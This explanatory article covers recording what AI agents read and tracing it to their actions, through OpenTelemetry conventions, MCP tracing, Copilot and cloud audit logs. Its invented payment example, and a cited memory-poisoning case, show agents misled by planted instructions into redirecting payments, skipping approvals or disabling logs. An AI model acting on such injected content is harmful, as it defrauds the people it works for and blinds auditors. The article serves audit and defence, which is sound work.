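# Read-path observability for AI systems: recording what an agent reads and tracing it to what it does

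## What an agent reads, and why auditors need a record of it

Read-path observability means recording what an AI agent reads and connecting those reads with what the agent later does. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses a tool call and receives the result. A tool is any function the surrounding software lets the model call, from a web search to a bank transfer. When an agent pays the wrong account or sends out a confidential file, the cause may be something it read many steps earlier.

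"Read-path observability" is a descriptive name. Most of the literature uses the terms agent observability, audit trails or execution provenance, none of which singles out reading. Observability comes from software operations. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that helps programs emit records of their own activity, defines it in its *Observability primer* as the ability to understand a system from outside by asking questions about it without knowing its inner workings. Audit trails come from governance. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines one as a chronological, tamper-evident record that connects technical decisions with the people who own and approve them, and applies the idea to a model's whole life, from pretraining to monitoring. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 works in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and use "execution provenance"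 for a structured representation of a single run, covering its documents, its steps and the relations among them.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. Other agents follow the same basic cycle:

1. The agent's software assembles the context, which is all the text the model will have when it produces its next output. At the start this holds the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools.
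2. The model produces an output: either a final answer or a request for a tool call.
3. If the output requests a tool call, the software carries it out.
4. The software adds the result to the context and queries the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user and requests no more tools.

In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model first outputs a call to a shell command that prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends the file's text to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of such calls.

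Codex resends the whole conversation with every query, so each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one. A file that the agent printed at step 3 is therefore still in the context at step 40, and a saved copy of the step 40 request would show nearly everything the model had available. But when the conversation grows too long, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted so the user can't read it. Anthropic offers a similar feature that clears old tool results as the context fills up. The context at the end of a long run may contain no trace of a document that influenced the run in the middle, so the software has to record each read when it happens.

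### The kinds of read

A read is any event that brings outside content into the context, or into a program that the agent runs. The user's own message is usually a small part of it, as Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) points out. The kinds are:

- User input: the request itself, and whatever the user pastes or attaches.
- System instructions: standing text from the developer or operator, such as permissions and house rules.
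- Retrieved passages: extracts that a search system picks from a collection of documents.
- Tool results: database rows, web pages, emails, replies from other services, error messages.
- Files: documents that the agent opens, and files that its software loads unasked at the start of a session.
- Memory: notes that the agent or its user saved in an earlier session.
- Messages from other agents: tasks handed down, and results handed back.

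These overlap. A file that a shell command prints arrives as a tool result, and an email may reach the agent through a search system. An auditor will usually want to know both where the text came from and how it reached the model. The route from source to model is called the "read path".

Agents do many of these reads without anybody asking. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now saves memories automatically. When Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own use of it, they found single requests that contained contradictory instructions, such as one to leave documentation as appropriate and another to add no comments. The user who typed the request may not have known about either instruction.

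Reads made by programs that the agent runs are the easiest to miss. Suppose an agent starts a script that goes through a customer table, deletes some rows and prints "done". The customer data determines which rows the script deletes, but it never enters the context, so a record built only from the model's inputs would capture just the word "done" from the script's run.

### Logs, traces, provenance and principals

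The terms log, span and trace come from software monitoring. OpenTelemetry defines a log as a timestamped message that a program emits. A log on its own usually lacks context, such as where in the program the call came from. A span is one timed operation, with a name, a start, an end and attributes such as the address of the page requested. A trace collects the spans that belong to one request as it passes through several services. An agent's trace records one run, and each model query or tool call is a span within it.

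Provenance is an older and broader idea than tracing. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), a guide to the web's standard vocabulary for provenance, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which can be used to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. A trace gives the order and nesting of steps, while a provenance record adds typed links, such as one showing that an item derives from another.

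A principal is the person, service or agent under whose authority an access takes place. An agent's access often has several principals: the employee who made the request, the account the agent logs in with, and perhaps a second agent that passed the task along.

### Exposure and influence

Exposure means the content was available to the model before the action. Influence means the action would have been different, or less likely, without the content. Nearly every difficulty in the subject arises because a model can be exposed to content without being influenced by it.

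Wang and colleagues make much the same distinction between "use" and "depend-on". The agent's software can log use as it happens. Dependence is a claim about what would have happened without the content, so someone has to establish it, for example by removing the content and running the step again. They argue that finer logging therefore does not help, because even a log of every word the model processed records only exposure. They advise anyone building an auditable agent to log at the level of steps and spend the remaining money on the ability to replay them.

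Exposure records are therefore useful but limited. If a document's text reached neither the model nor any program it ran, a complete record can rule out that document as a direct influence on the action. But the record cannot prove that a document influenced the action, even if it shows that the model read it.

A tool result can also influence a decision without justifying it, as Wang and colleagues note, and a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. An auditor may want to know both why the agent paid and whether it had good grounds to.

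### A payment to the wrong account

The following example is invented, and it recurs in the sections that follow. An employee asks a company's accounts-payable agent to pay a supplier. The agent makes five reads and takes two actions:

| Label | What happens | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The agent reads an invoice for €9,400 | File |
| R2 | It reads the supplier's record, which gives bank account A | Tool result |
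| R3 | It reads an email giving a new account, B | Tool result |
| R4 | It reads a stored note that payments under €10,000 need no second approval | Memory |
| R5 | It reads a staff file that has nothing to do with the payment | File |
| A1 | It changes the supplier's record from account A to account B | Action |
| A2 | It pays €9,400 to account B without asking for approval | Action |

By the time the agent changes the record, all five reads are in its context, so exposure alone does not distinguish the staff file from the email.

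Account number B appears in the email and in nothing else the agent read, so the email very likely supplied the number in the changed record. The missing approval is harder to trace. It is a step the agent left out, so the payment order contains no words that can be matched to the stored note. The note may have led the agent to skip approval, or the agent may have had no instruction to seek approval and would have paid at once with or without the note. A log of the run would look the same in both cases.

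The log also looks the same whether the email came from a fraudster or from a supplier that really had changed banks.

### What the auditor has to ask

Suppose the supplier complains a month later that no money has arrived. The auditor might first open the supplier's record, which shows account B, the same account the payment went to. Everything appears regular because the agent's own change (A1) has overwritten the evidence. So the auditor needs to know what the agent read, as it was at the time. The record's title and the time of access would not be enough.

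Auditors also need to know under whose authority the agent read and acted. The employee who made the request may have been allowed to order a payment but not to change a supplier's bank details or open a colleague's staff file. If the agent has wider access than the employee, an ordinary request can lead to access that the company would have refused the employee.

The auditor next has to determine what each read changed, because the remedy depends on it. If the email caused the change of account, the company needs a check on new bank details. If the note suppressed the approval, somebody must find out who wrote the note and which other payments it affected. Finally, the auditor has to ask whether the record can be trusted, since whoever arranged the fraud would have a motive to edit it, and an embarrassed finance department might too.

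That makes four questions: what was read, under whose authority, what it changed, and whether the record can be trusted. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an agent that reads customer records and sends an email disclosing too much, and lists five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Khare's *The agent observability gap*, written from a developer's point of view, includes what the run cost. The list here differs from both in starting with what the agent read rather than what it did.

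Compliance is not one of the four questions because it depends on their answers. Nian and colleagues consider rules that a machine can check against a record, and allow three outcomes: the run complied, the run violated the rule, or the record cannot decide. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the record can never decide, however many events the log holds. Suppose the company requires a second approval for any payment to an account changed within the last 30 days. Checking the €9,400 payment requires knowing when the account was changed and whether a second approval was given. If the log format omits approvals, the record cannot show whether any such payment complied.

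Standards bodies are still collecting answers. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose work on linking agents to specific users, logging what agents do and tracking where their prompts and input data come from. They also ask the public, among other things, how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to bind an agent's action to a human authorization. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

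### Four ways a log falls short

Each question has a matching failure: missing reads, missing authority, missing links to actions and missing assurance.

In August 2025, some file details turned out to be missing from the audit logs of Microsoft's Copilot, a widely sold AI assistant. Microsoft documents that these logs record who used Copilot, when and where, with references to the files and sites it accessed. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Redmond, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the fault after somebody notified its security response centre. Microsoft did not tell customers that their earlier logs might be incomplete, according to the OECD incident database entry *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025). An investigator who searched those logs for an affected file would have found nothing and could easily have concluded that Copilot had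 never accessed it. By contrast, the US State Department detected an intrusion into its Exchange Online mailboxes in 2023 because it had a log of mail reads.

A log entry for a read can also be too incomplete to be useful. Nian and colleagues describe a database call that is logged without its query or the data it returned. In the payment example, such an entry would show that the agent consulted the supplier database, but not that the database returned account A, which is the fact that matters.

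When a log doesn't show who authorized an action, it has usually recorded only the last agent in a chain of delegation. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that hands a task to a second agent. The second agent picks a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records the second agent and nobody before it. In the payment case, the log would likewise show the agent's own service account but not the employee. Khare adds that most agent frameworks do not log permission checks, so even a proper authorization leaves no proof.

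Links are missing when a log records every event but not the connections between them. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that monitoring tools show fine-grained events but leave reviewers to reconstruct which ones mattered for a given conclusion. In an example close to the payment one, Wang and colleagues note that a flat log may show that an agent fetched a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model.

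Memory extends this gap across sessions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a failure in which an agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction, and the page is so long that the software compacts the context and drops one of the user's restrictions. Text from the page is then saved to memory, and in a later session the agent retrieves it and takes a prohibited action. The stored note about approvals (R4) could have originated in the same way. A trace of the payment run would contain the note but not its source, because the read that produced it is in another trace, perhaps from weeks earlier.

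Without assurance, even a full and well-connected record is poor evidence, because its keeper can rewrite it. Only two of the earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues compared offered any protection against undetected changes. Wang and colleagues found the same gap in the monitoring and provenance systems they reviewed, and concluded that a trace is only as trustworthy as the party holding it. For the €9,400 payment, that party is the company's finance department, or an intruder using one of its logins. If the log is an ordinary database table, either could delete the row for the email (R3) and leave no sign that the agent had read it.

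## Recording reads inside the agent software

The agent's software assembles the context before each query to the model, so it handles nearly everything the model receives and is the first place to record reads. In the payment example, the most important read is R3, the email that gave the new account number. It passes through several steps between the mailbox and the model, and the software can record it at each one.

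### From the mailbox to the model

Suppose the agent finds the email with a search tool. To fill in the invented example:

1. The query: the model outputs a call to the mail search tool, with the supplier's name and the words "bank details".
2. The candidates: the search system finds 12 matching emails and gives each a relevance score.
3. The passages kept: the search tool keeps the three emails with the highest scores and drops the other nine.
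4. The tool result: the tool hands the text of those three emails to the agent's software.
5. Truncation: the software cuts every tool result at 4,000 characters, and the third email falls beyond the limit. (Other agents have a second model write a summary instead.)
6. The final context: the software adds the remaining text to the conversation and sends everything to the model.

"Retrieved", "returned" and "placed in the context" are three different events here. The search system retrieved 12 emails, the tool returned three, and the software placed two in the context. Suppose two of the other emails contained warnings:

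| Email | Retrieved | Returned | Placed in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3, which gives account B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A reminder from the finance department to phone suppliers before changing their bank details | Yes | Yes | No, beyond the length limit |
| Last year's notice from the supplier that it never changes bank details by email | Yes | No, ranked ninth | No |

The model never received either warning because of the search settings and the length limit, so stricter instructions to the agent would not have helped. An auditor who had only the list of candidates would wrongly conclude that the agent ignored two warnings, and one who had only the tool result might conclude that it ignored one.

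Summaries make this harder. If a second model had condensed the three emails, the context might contain none of their original wording, and the summary might have left out the reminder or garbled the account number. The record must then include both the summary and a list of the texts it was made from, and the same applies to compaction.

If a company can record only one of these steps, it should choose the final context, because that is what the model received. But the final context often doesn't show where its text came from. A paragraph from an email can look like a paragraph from a web page. So the software should record the text and its source when the tool returns it, record the text again when it goes to the model, and give both entries the same identifier. The search candidates are harder to record, since the search often runs inside another company's service and the agent's software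 receives only the result.

### The fields of a read record

An adequate record has to answer the auditor's first two questions, what the agent read and under whose authority. It also needs enough identifiers for somebody to connect the read with later actions. For R3 it might look like this:

| Field | Entry for R3 |
|---|---|
| Resource identifier | Message 4471 in the accounts-payable mailbox |
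| Version or content hash | `9f2c…` for the email as stored; `b07e…` for the text sent to the model |
| Part read | Body, characters 1 to 1,180 of 1,180; attachment not opened |
| Stage | Placed in the context of model call 4 |
| Time | 6 October 2026, 09:14:22 UTC |
| Principal | The employee who made the request, and the agent's service account |
| Run and span identifiers | Run `7c1e…`, span `a3f0…` |
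| Sensitivity label | Internal |

A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. The record has one hash of the stored email and another of the text the model received, because the software usually converts an email's formatting to plain text, and may shorten it, before passing it to the model. An auditor needs the first hash to match the entry to the mailbox easily, and the second to confirm what the model received.

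Recording which part of a document the agent read matters most for long documents. If an agent opens the first 200 lines of a contract and the penalty clause is on line 900, someone who sees only the file's name in the log would think the agent knew about the penalty. The software should copy the sensitivity label at the time of the read, since somebody may relabel the file later. The entry should also name both principals.

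### Content, hash or reference

The software can store the text itself, a hash of it, or only a reference such as a file path or message number. This choice affects what an auditor can do later, especially whether anyone can replay the step with the same input or with one item changed.

| What the software stored | If the source is unchanged | If the source has changed or gone |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Replay works | Replay works |
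| Hash and reference | Replay works, and the hash confirms that the text is the same | The hash reveals the change, but replay needs an identical copy from somewhere else |
| Reference with a version number | Replay works | Replay works if the source keeps old versions |
| Reference only | Replay works, but nothing confirms that the text is the same | Replay fails, or runs on the wrong text without anyone noticing |

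For example, the agent later overwrote the supplier's record (R2), so a reference to it now leads to account B, and a replay would give the model the wrong input. A hash would show that the record has changed since the agent read it, but would not reveal the old account number. The auditor could guess the number, perhaps from an old bank statement showing account A, then rebuild the record with it and check whether the hash matches. Storing the content removes the need to guess, but takes more space and increases the privacy risk.

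Replaying the payment decision requires the email and everything else in the context, in the right order, along with the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, and the model's exact version and settings.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

A company can design such records itself, but then its monitoring tools may not understand another vendor's agent. OpenTelemetry publishes "semantic conventions", which are agreed names for the fields that programs attach to their spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call to a model, each tool execution and each retrieval. Three of the fields correspond closely to the three events in the email example:

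- `gen_ai.retrieval.documents`, on the retrieval span, lists the documents that the search found. Each entry should have at least an identifier and a relevance score.
- `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, on the tool span, holds what the tool returned.
- `gen_ai.input.messages`, on the model-call span, holds the conversation sent to the model, in order.

Each tool call also has an identifier that appears in the messages, so an auditor can match the mail search with the text that reached the model.

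Standing instructions may go in another field, `gen_ai.system_instructions`, if the software sends them separately from the conversation. Some agents load their memory into the standing instructions at the start of a session, without a tool call. If R4, the stored note about approvals, were loaded this way, it would have no tool span, and an auditor who had captured only tool results and messages would not find it.

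All four of these fields are optional, and OpenTelemetry recommends that software leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user switches capture on. This is because the content is often large and sensitive, regulations may restrict keeping it, and the engineers who monitor a system's performance should not necessarily see its users' data. The default is reasonable for a monitoring tool but poor for audit. For R3, the default record would show that the agent ran a mail search at 09:14 and then called a model, with the model's name and the number of tokens (the word fragments into which text is split for a model). It would not contain the query, the emails or account B, though a jump in the token count would suggest that the search had brought in a lot of text.

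OpenTelemetry describes three patterns of use: record no content, put the content on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. It recommends external storage for production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern. Such a reference is much better than a file path, because it leads to the company's own saved copy rather than to a source that may change. External storage also helps with audits. Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money, which would lose some reads at random, but OpenTelemetry recommends uploading the content whether or not the trace is in the sample.

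The conventions were still partly unfinished when OpenTelemetry moved them to a new location in 2026. They had only a to-do note in place of a common way to record references to stored content. They also let software truncate the messages it recorded. An auditor who finds half an email in `gen_ai.input.messages` therefore can't tell from that field alone whether the model received only that half or the software cut the email when recording it.

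Some fields of an adequate read record have no standard name. The full list of fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has none for a document's version, hash or sensitivity label, or for the part that was read. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier, name and version and for the conversation, but not for the employee who made the request. Developers can add their own fields, but other companies' tools won't recognize them.

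### How settled the conventions are

OpenTelemetry formed its generative AI working group in April 2024 to trace calls to models, according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor. The group later took on agents, tool calls and content capture. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions into a separate repository, `semantic-conventions-genai`, so that they could change on their own schedule. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) reports that the repository marks them as "Development", meaning not yet stable, and that it had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

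Two agents in the same company may record the same thing under different names. Before the move, OpenTelemetry asked that existing software not switch to newer versions of the conventions by default, so that updates wouldn't break dashboards. Older software puts the prompt in `gen_ai.prompt`, a field OpenTelemetry has since removed. A search for the newer field would return nothing from that software, and an auditor could mistake this for a run with no recorded input.

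Coverage also varies, because somebody has to add recording to each agent framework separately. They have to find suitable places in its code, match its operations to the conventions, test the result and keep it working as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which a team of AI agents does much of this work and engineers review it. Automatic recording may also miss tool calls made by a developer's own code, in which case the developer has to add the span by hand.

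Model providers have begun to supply traces themselves. Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its Claude Platform as a public beta in October 2026, so developers can send traces from Claude-based agents to the monitoring tools they already use, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026).

### Tracing through the Model Context Protocol

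Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. The agent's side runs an MCP client, which connects to each data source or service through an MCP server. If the mail search runs on such a server, part of R3's path lies outside the agent's software, and there must be a way to match the client's and server's records to the same run.

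The current MCP release, of 28 July 2026, provides one. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves three names for trace information in the metadata of a message: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. The first is the important one. The specification gives this example:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The four parts are the format's version, the identifier of the whole trace, the identifier of the span that made the request, and a flag showing whether the sender is recording the trace. When the agent calls the mail search, its software puts its trace and span identifiers in this field. The mail server starts a span with the same trace identifier and marks the agent's span as its parent. If the server queries a database, it can pass the identifiers on. An auditor can then see one tree from the employee's request to the database query.

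Traces could be connected only if all the software used the same names. Some software already used them, but the accepted proposal from the Model Context Protocol project points out that a developer who chose a slightly different name would have broken the connection.

The identifiers must follow the standard format "when present", but nothing requires a client to include them or a server to record anything. If the mail server ignores the field, the auditor has to match the server's log to the agent's by time and guess which search belonged to which run.

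Duraphe argues in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that MCP has improved control over access but lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. The July release does standardize how trace identifiers are passed along, so the claim is too strong on tracing. It is fair on logging, because the same release deprecated MCP's own logging feature, and the maintainers recommend OpenTelemetry or ordinary program logs instead. Companies that want a record of reads must therefore set it up outside the protocol.

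The release also removes sessions from MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a server can't assume that two requests on the same connection belong to the same conversation. This makes trace identifiers more useful to auditors, who can no longer use session numbers to link requests. Each request should also carry the client's name and version. The client fills these in itself and the protocol doesn't check them, so they can help with debugging but can't prove who the principal is.

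Caching may matter more. A server can now specify how long the content of a resource, such as a file, stays valid and whether it is safe to share between users. The client may then reuse its copy without asking the server again. If an agent reads a price list at 9:00 and again from its saved copy at 9:20, the server's log shows one read. Only the agent's software can record the second, which might be for a different employee if the copy is shareable.

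### Microsoft's Copilot audit record

Copilot's audit log is a record of reads that many companies already have. Microsoft documents a field called `AccessedResources`, which lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed in response to a request. Each entry can contain:

- `ID`, a unique identifier, such as a file's number in OneDrive or an email's in Outlook
- `SiteUrl`, the item's address, which may be a full file path
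- `ListItemUniqueId`, an identifier for items in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system
- `Type` and `Name`, for instance "docx" and "Document1.docx"
- `SensitivityLabelId`, the label on the item, which helps to show whether Copilot used sensitive material
- `Action`, usually read, create or modify
- `PolicyDetails`, for cases in which Copilot referred to a policy

This identifies items more clearly than the record for R3 does. It would be hard to confuse one item with another, and the sensitivity label is included. The rest of the audit record includes the user, the time of the interaction and, if there was an agent, the agent and its version.

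But the documented fields don't include a content hash, the file's version or which part of the file was read. An entry for "Document1.docx" with the action "Read" doesn't show which day's text Copilot used, or which pages. If SharePoint has kept the file's earlier versions, the auditor can reasonably guess that Copilot used the one that was current at the time of the interaction, but can't confirm it. "Accessed" could also mean that the text reached the model, or only that Copilot opened the file and then discarded it.

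Audit records also give little detail about how reads connect to what happened next. A record usually covers one prompt and its response, and includes identifiers for both messages but not their text. If Copilot read six files and then wrote one answer, the record lists all six with the answer but doesn't show the order in which Copilot read them or at which step it read each one.

A search for reads that covers only `AccessedResources` could miss information in two other fields. `Contexts` identifies the document, chat or meeting the user was in at the time. `AISystemPlugin` contains the value `BingWebSearch` if Copilot used the public web, but that value does not identify which pages it used.

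### The 2025 defect

All of this depends on the entry existing, and until August 2025 some entries were missing. Zack Korman, a security researcher, reported the defect to Microsoft, which rated it "important" and fixed it on 17 August, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Microsoft reportedly did not notify customers or give the defect a CVE, the public catalogue number that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. A team that relied on CVE notices would have had no prompt to review its old logs.

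Redmond tested the repaired case once after the fix and found that the audit record listed the files Copilot had consulted. Redmond also found a list of consulted files in a separate compliance record, which Microsoft keeps in the user's mailbox, and mentions a programming interface that provides details of the same interactions. An investigator can compare these records, but agreement between them is only modest evidence that they are complete, because Microsoft's software produces all of them and one fault could affect several.

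The code that fetches content for an agent should write the log entry before passing the content on, and nothing that happens afterwards should affect whether the read is recorded. The simplest way to do this is to route every tool's reads through one shared function that writes the entry. Then no tool's developer has to remember to add logging. Where the data is sensitive, the function should block the read if it can't write the entry, although a broken log would then stop the agent from working.

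The software also needs to record the files and memories it loads at the start of a session, even though no tool call brings them in. It can then compare the context with the read records before each model query. Any outside text without a matching record is a read that the log missed. This check can't detect a read that bypasses the agent's software, such as a script reading the customer table. The database may still have a record of that read, but possibly only under the script's login.

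## Recording reads at the data source, and under whose name

The system that holds the data can keep its own log of reads. A storage service can log each file it sends, and a mail server each message, regardless of which program requested it. This covers even a script that reads through a customer table, because the database can log the script's query.

A log entry usually records the time, the operation, the object's identifier, the account that made the request and the network address it came from, but rarely the object's content. If the company in the payment example keeps its invoices in S3, Amazon's storage service, opening the invoice (R1) is a `GetObject` operation. The log can show which account fetched which file and when, but not that the invoice was for €9,400.

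The data source writes this log independently of the agent, so the log still includes a read if a developer forgets to add logging to a tool. Anyone who wants to hide the read has to alter two logs, which often have different administrators. That protection disappears if the agent's account can change the audit settings. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says in its *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) that intruders often disable logging. An agent with administrator rights could do the same because of a mistake or a planted instruction.

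### Read logs are usually off

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, records activity in CloudTrail, which classes object reads as "data events". AWS's *Logging data events* explains that CloudTrail does not log these by default. Customers have to add each type of resource they want logged, and AWS charges extra for the events, of which there can be a great many. To control the cost, customers can limit logging to certain storage folders or operations, or to writes alone. A company that logs only writes would have no record of the agent opening the invoice.

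CloudTrail's data events also include activity on the memory that AWS hosts for agents and on its "knowledge bases", the document collections that agents search. If the stored note about approvals (R4) were in such a memory, the company could log the agent's access to it only if the company had already turned on that type of event.

Google and Microsoft have similar defaults:

| Provider | Log of reads | Default | How a read can still be missing |
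|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | CloudTrail data events | Off | The customer selected other folders, or writes only |
| Google Cloud | Data Access audit logs | Off, except for most of BigQuery, its data warehouse | The customer exempted the account, or the file is public |
| Microsoft Azure (file storage) | Resource logs | Not stored until the customer creates a setting | The setting covers another storage account, or not the "read" category |

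Google's log of configuration changes is always on, but its read log is not, because of the volume of entries, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* explains that if an organization turns on the read log for all its projects, a project's administrators can't turn it off, but they can exempt particular accounts. An agent's service account may produce more entries than any employee, so administrators may be tempted to exempt it. Google also has a separate audit setting for its MCP servers.

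Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage* explains that the service generates logs automatically, but nobody can search them until the customer chooses where to store them. The customer has to make this choice for each resource and each log category, so a company can have a full log of writes and none of reads.

These defaults make sense for a company that wants to keep its bill down. But a read log won't include reads made before it was switched on, and a company with a legal duty to log access can't assume that the default settings meet that duty.

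### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators linked to the Chinese government read mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The main account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 that let it forge tokens, the signed credentials that a service accepts in place of a password. It entered the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

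The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, because it had a log of mail reads and a rule for searching it. The log consists of `MailItemsAccessed` events, which Exchange writes when any program accesses mail. The department's security team had listed the applications that normally opened its mailboxes and written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when the pattern changed. On 16 June 2023 the rule raised several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

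*Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (CISA and FBI, 2023) reports that the clue to the intrusion was an application identifier that did not usually access mail at the department. The two agencies knew of no other log that would have shown the intrusion. CISA later imitated the intruders' method, apart from the forgery, and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating these log entries. This is good evidence for keeping the log at the source, because the intruders left a record of what they read even though they completely controlled their own software.

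But at the time, Microsoft supplied `MailItemsAccessed` only to customers who bought its premium audit product, which the State Department had through its G5 licence. Few if any of the other victims had it. When the Commerce Department learned on 23 June that it was a victim, Microsoft switched on the fuller log, but couldn't supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. Commerce therefore depended on what Microsoft chose to share from other records. Microsoft first dated the theft to 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed access from 6 June. The British victims didn't have the log either, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not properly check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

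The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers stop charging extra for security logs of this kind. It also proposed a minimum standard under which all access to customers' business data, including the provider's own, would produce a log that customers could see at no extra charge and that would be kept by default for at least six months. The board added that customers who bought the log would still have had to analyse it, which few organizations did and smaller ones would find difficult.

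### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would widen access to the logs. It moved 30 types of log from the premium tier to the standard one, finishing in June 2024, according to CISA. `MailItemsAccessed` is now in the standard tier and on by default for users with Microsoft's main enterprise licences, E3 and E5. Microsoft keeps standard logs created since 17 October 2023 for 180 days instead of 90, which roughly matches the board's six months. It keeps premium customers' mail and document logs for a year.

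Some details still require the premium tier, including the sensitivity label of an accessed email. Microsoft moved the log of what users typed into mail and document searches to the standard tier, but CISA noted in January 2025 that customers had to switch it on. At that time, auditing was also off by default for some of Microsoft's small-business licences.

The mail log has limits even when it is on. Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of access:

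- "Bind" is access to an individual message. The log gives the message's identifier, but combines all such accesses within two minutes into one entry. It also drops repeated access to the same message within an hour, unless something such as the session or network address differs.
- "Sync" is the copying of mail to a desktop program. The log names only the folder, and Microsoft advises investigators to assume that every message in it is compromised.

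The log would identify the email with the new account number (R3) if the agent fetched it as an individual message, but would show only the inbox if the agent worked from a synced copy of the mailbox. Neither entry would prove that the model received the email, because Exchange logs the access whether or not anybody reads the message. For example, the agent's search tool might have opened all 12 emails it found, though only two ended up in the context.

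Exchange also stopped logging these records for 24 hours if a mailbox generated more than 1,000 of them in the previous 24. *What Did the Attacker Read?*, a guide for investigators from the security firm NVISO, still described this pause in October 2025. Microsoft's current instructions to investigators don't mention it, so Microsoft may have removed it. According to CISA, the pause affected fewer than one mailbox in a hundred, but an agent that reads mail all day seems more likely to trigger it than a person.

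### The name in the log

Exchange accepted the forged tokens as belonging to the mailbox owners, so a log that recorded only the user would have shown officials reading their own mail. The State Department caught the intruders because each log entry also records the application that acted on the user's behalf (`AppId`), alongside the user (`UserId`).

Agents create the same problem without any forgery. Suppose the accounts-payable agent looks up the supplier's record (R2), and the company's database writes one line for each read. The line depends on how the agent logs in:

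| How the agent logs in | Log line for R2 |
|---|---|
| With the employee's own token | `2026-10-06 09:13:51 READ supplier/2207 user=employee-118` |
| With a shared service account | `2026-10-06 09:13:51 READ supplier/2207 user=ap-agent` |
| With a delegated token | `2026-10-06 09:13:51 READ supplier/2207 user=employee-118 actor=ap-agent` |

The database would write the same first line if the employee had looked up the supplier by hand. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, from Auth0, a company that sells login software, describes this as the central difficulty in auditing agents. The agent may also work in the background, hours after the employee granted access. If the read turns out to be improper, the employee may take the blame for the agent's action or blame the agent for their own. A session identifier or an unusual network address may help to tell the two apart, but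 only if the auditor knows which sessions were the agent's.

The second line doesn't name the employee. If 200 people use the agent, every read is logged under `ap-agent`, and only the agent's own log can show who asked. A shared account also tends to have very wide access, since it has to serve everybody. The security firm Red Canary points out, for example, that an application in Microsoft's system can hold a permission, `Mail.Read`, that lets it read all users' mail. With a shared account, the document store would have checked only the agent's access, not the employee's, when the agent opened the staff file (R5), and would have logged an apparently ordinary read.

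The third line has both names. The data source can also check both before it releases anything, so it could refuse the staff file if employee 118 isn't allowed to open it.

### How a delegated token works

The usual way to get both names into the log is OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. An extension to it, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which the internet's standards body published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program swap one token for another. For R2 the exchange would go like this:

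1. The employee signs in, and the company's login server issues a token that names the employee.
2. The agent sends the login server that token, together with a token of its own, and asks for access to the supplier database.
3. The server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for this employee. The employee's token can include a field, `may_act`, that names who is allowed to.
4. The server issues a new token with the employee as the subject and the agent as the actor.
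5. The agent presents the new token to the database, which checks the signature and logs both names.

The important part of the new token is short:

`{ "sub": "employee-118", "act": { "sub": "ap-agent" } }`

If the agent passes the task to a second agent, the server can put one actor inside another:

`{ "sub": "employee-118", "act": { "sub": "mail-agent", "act": { "sub": "ap-agent" } } }`

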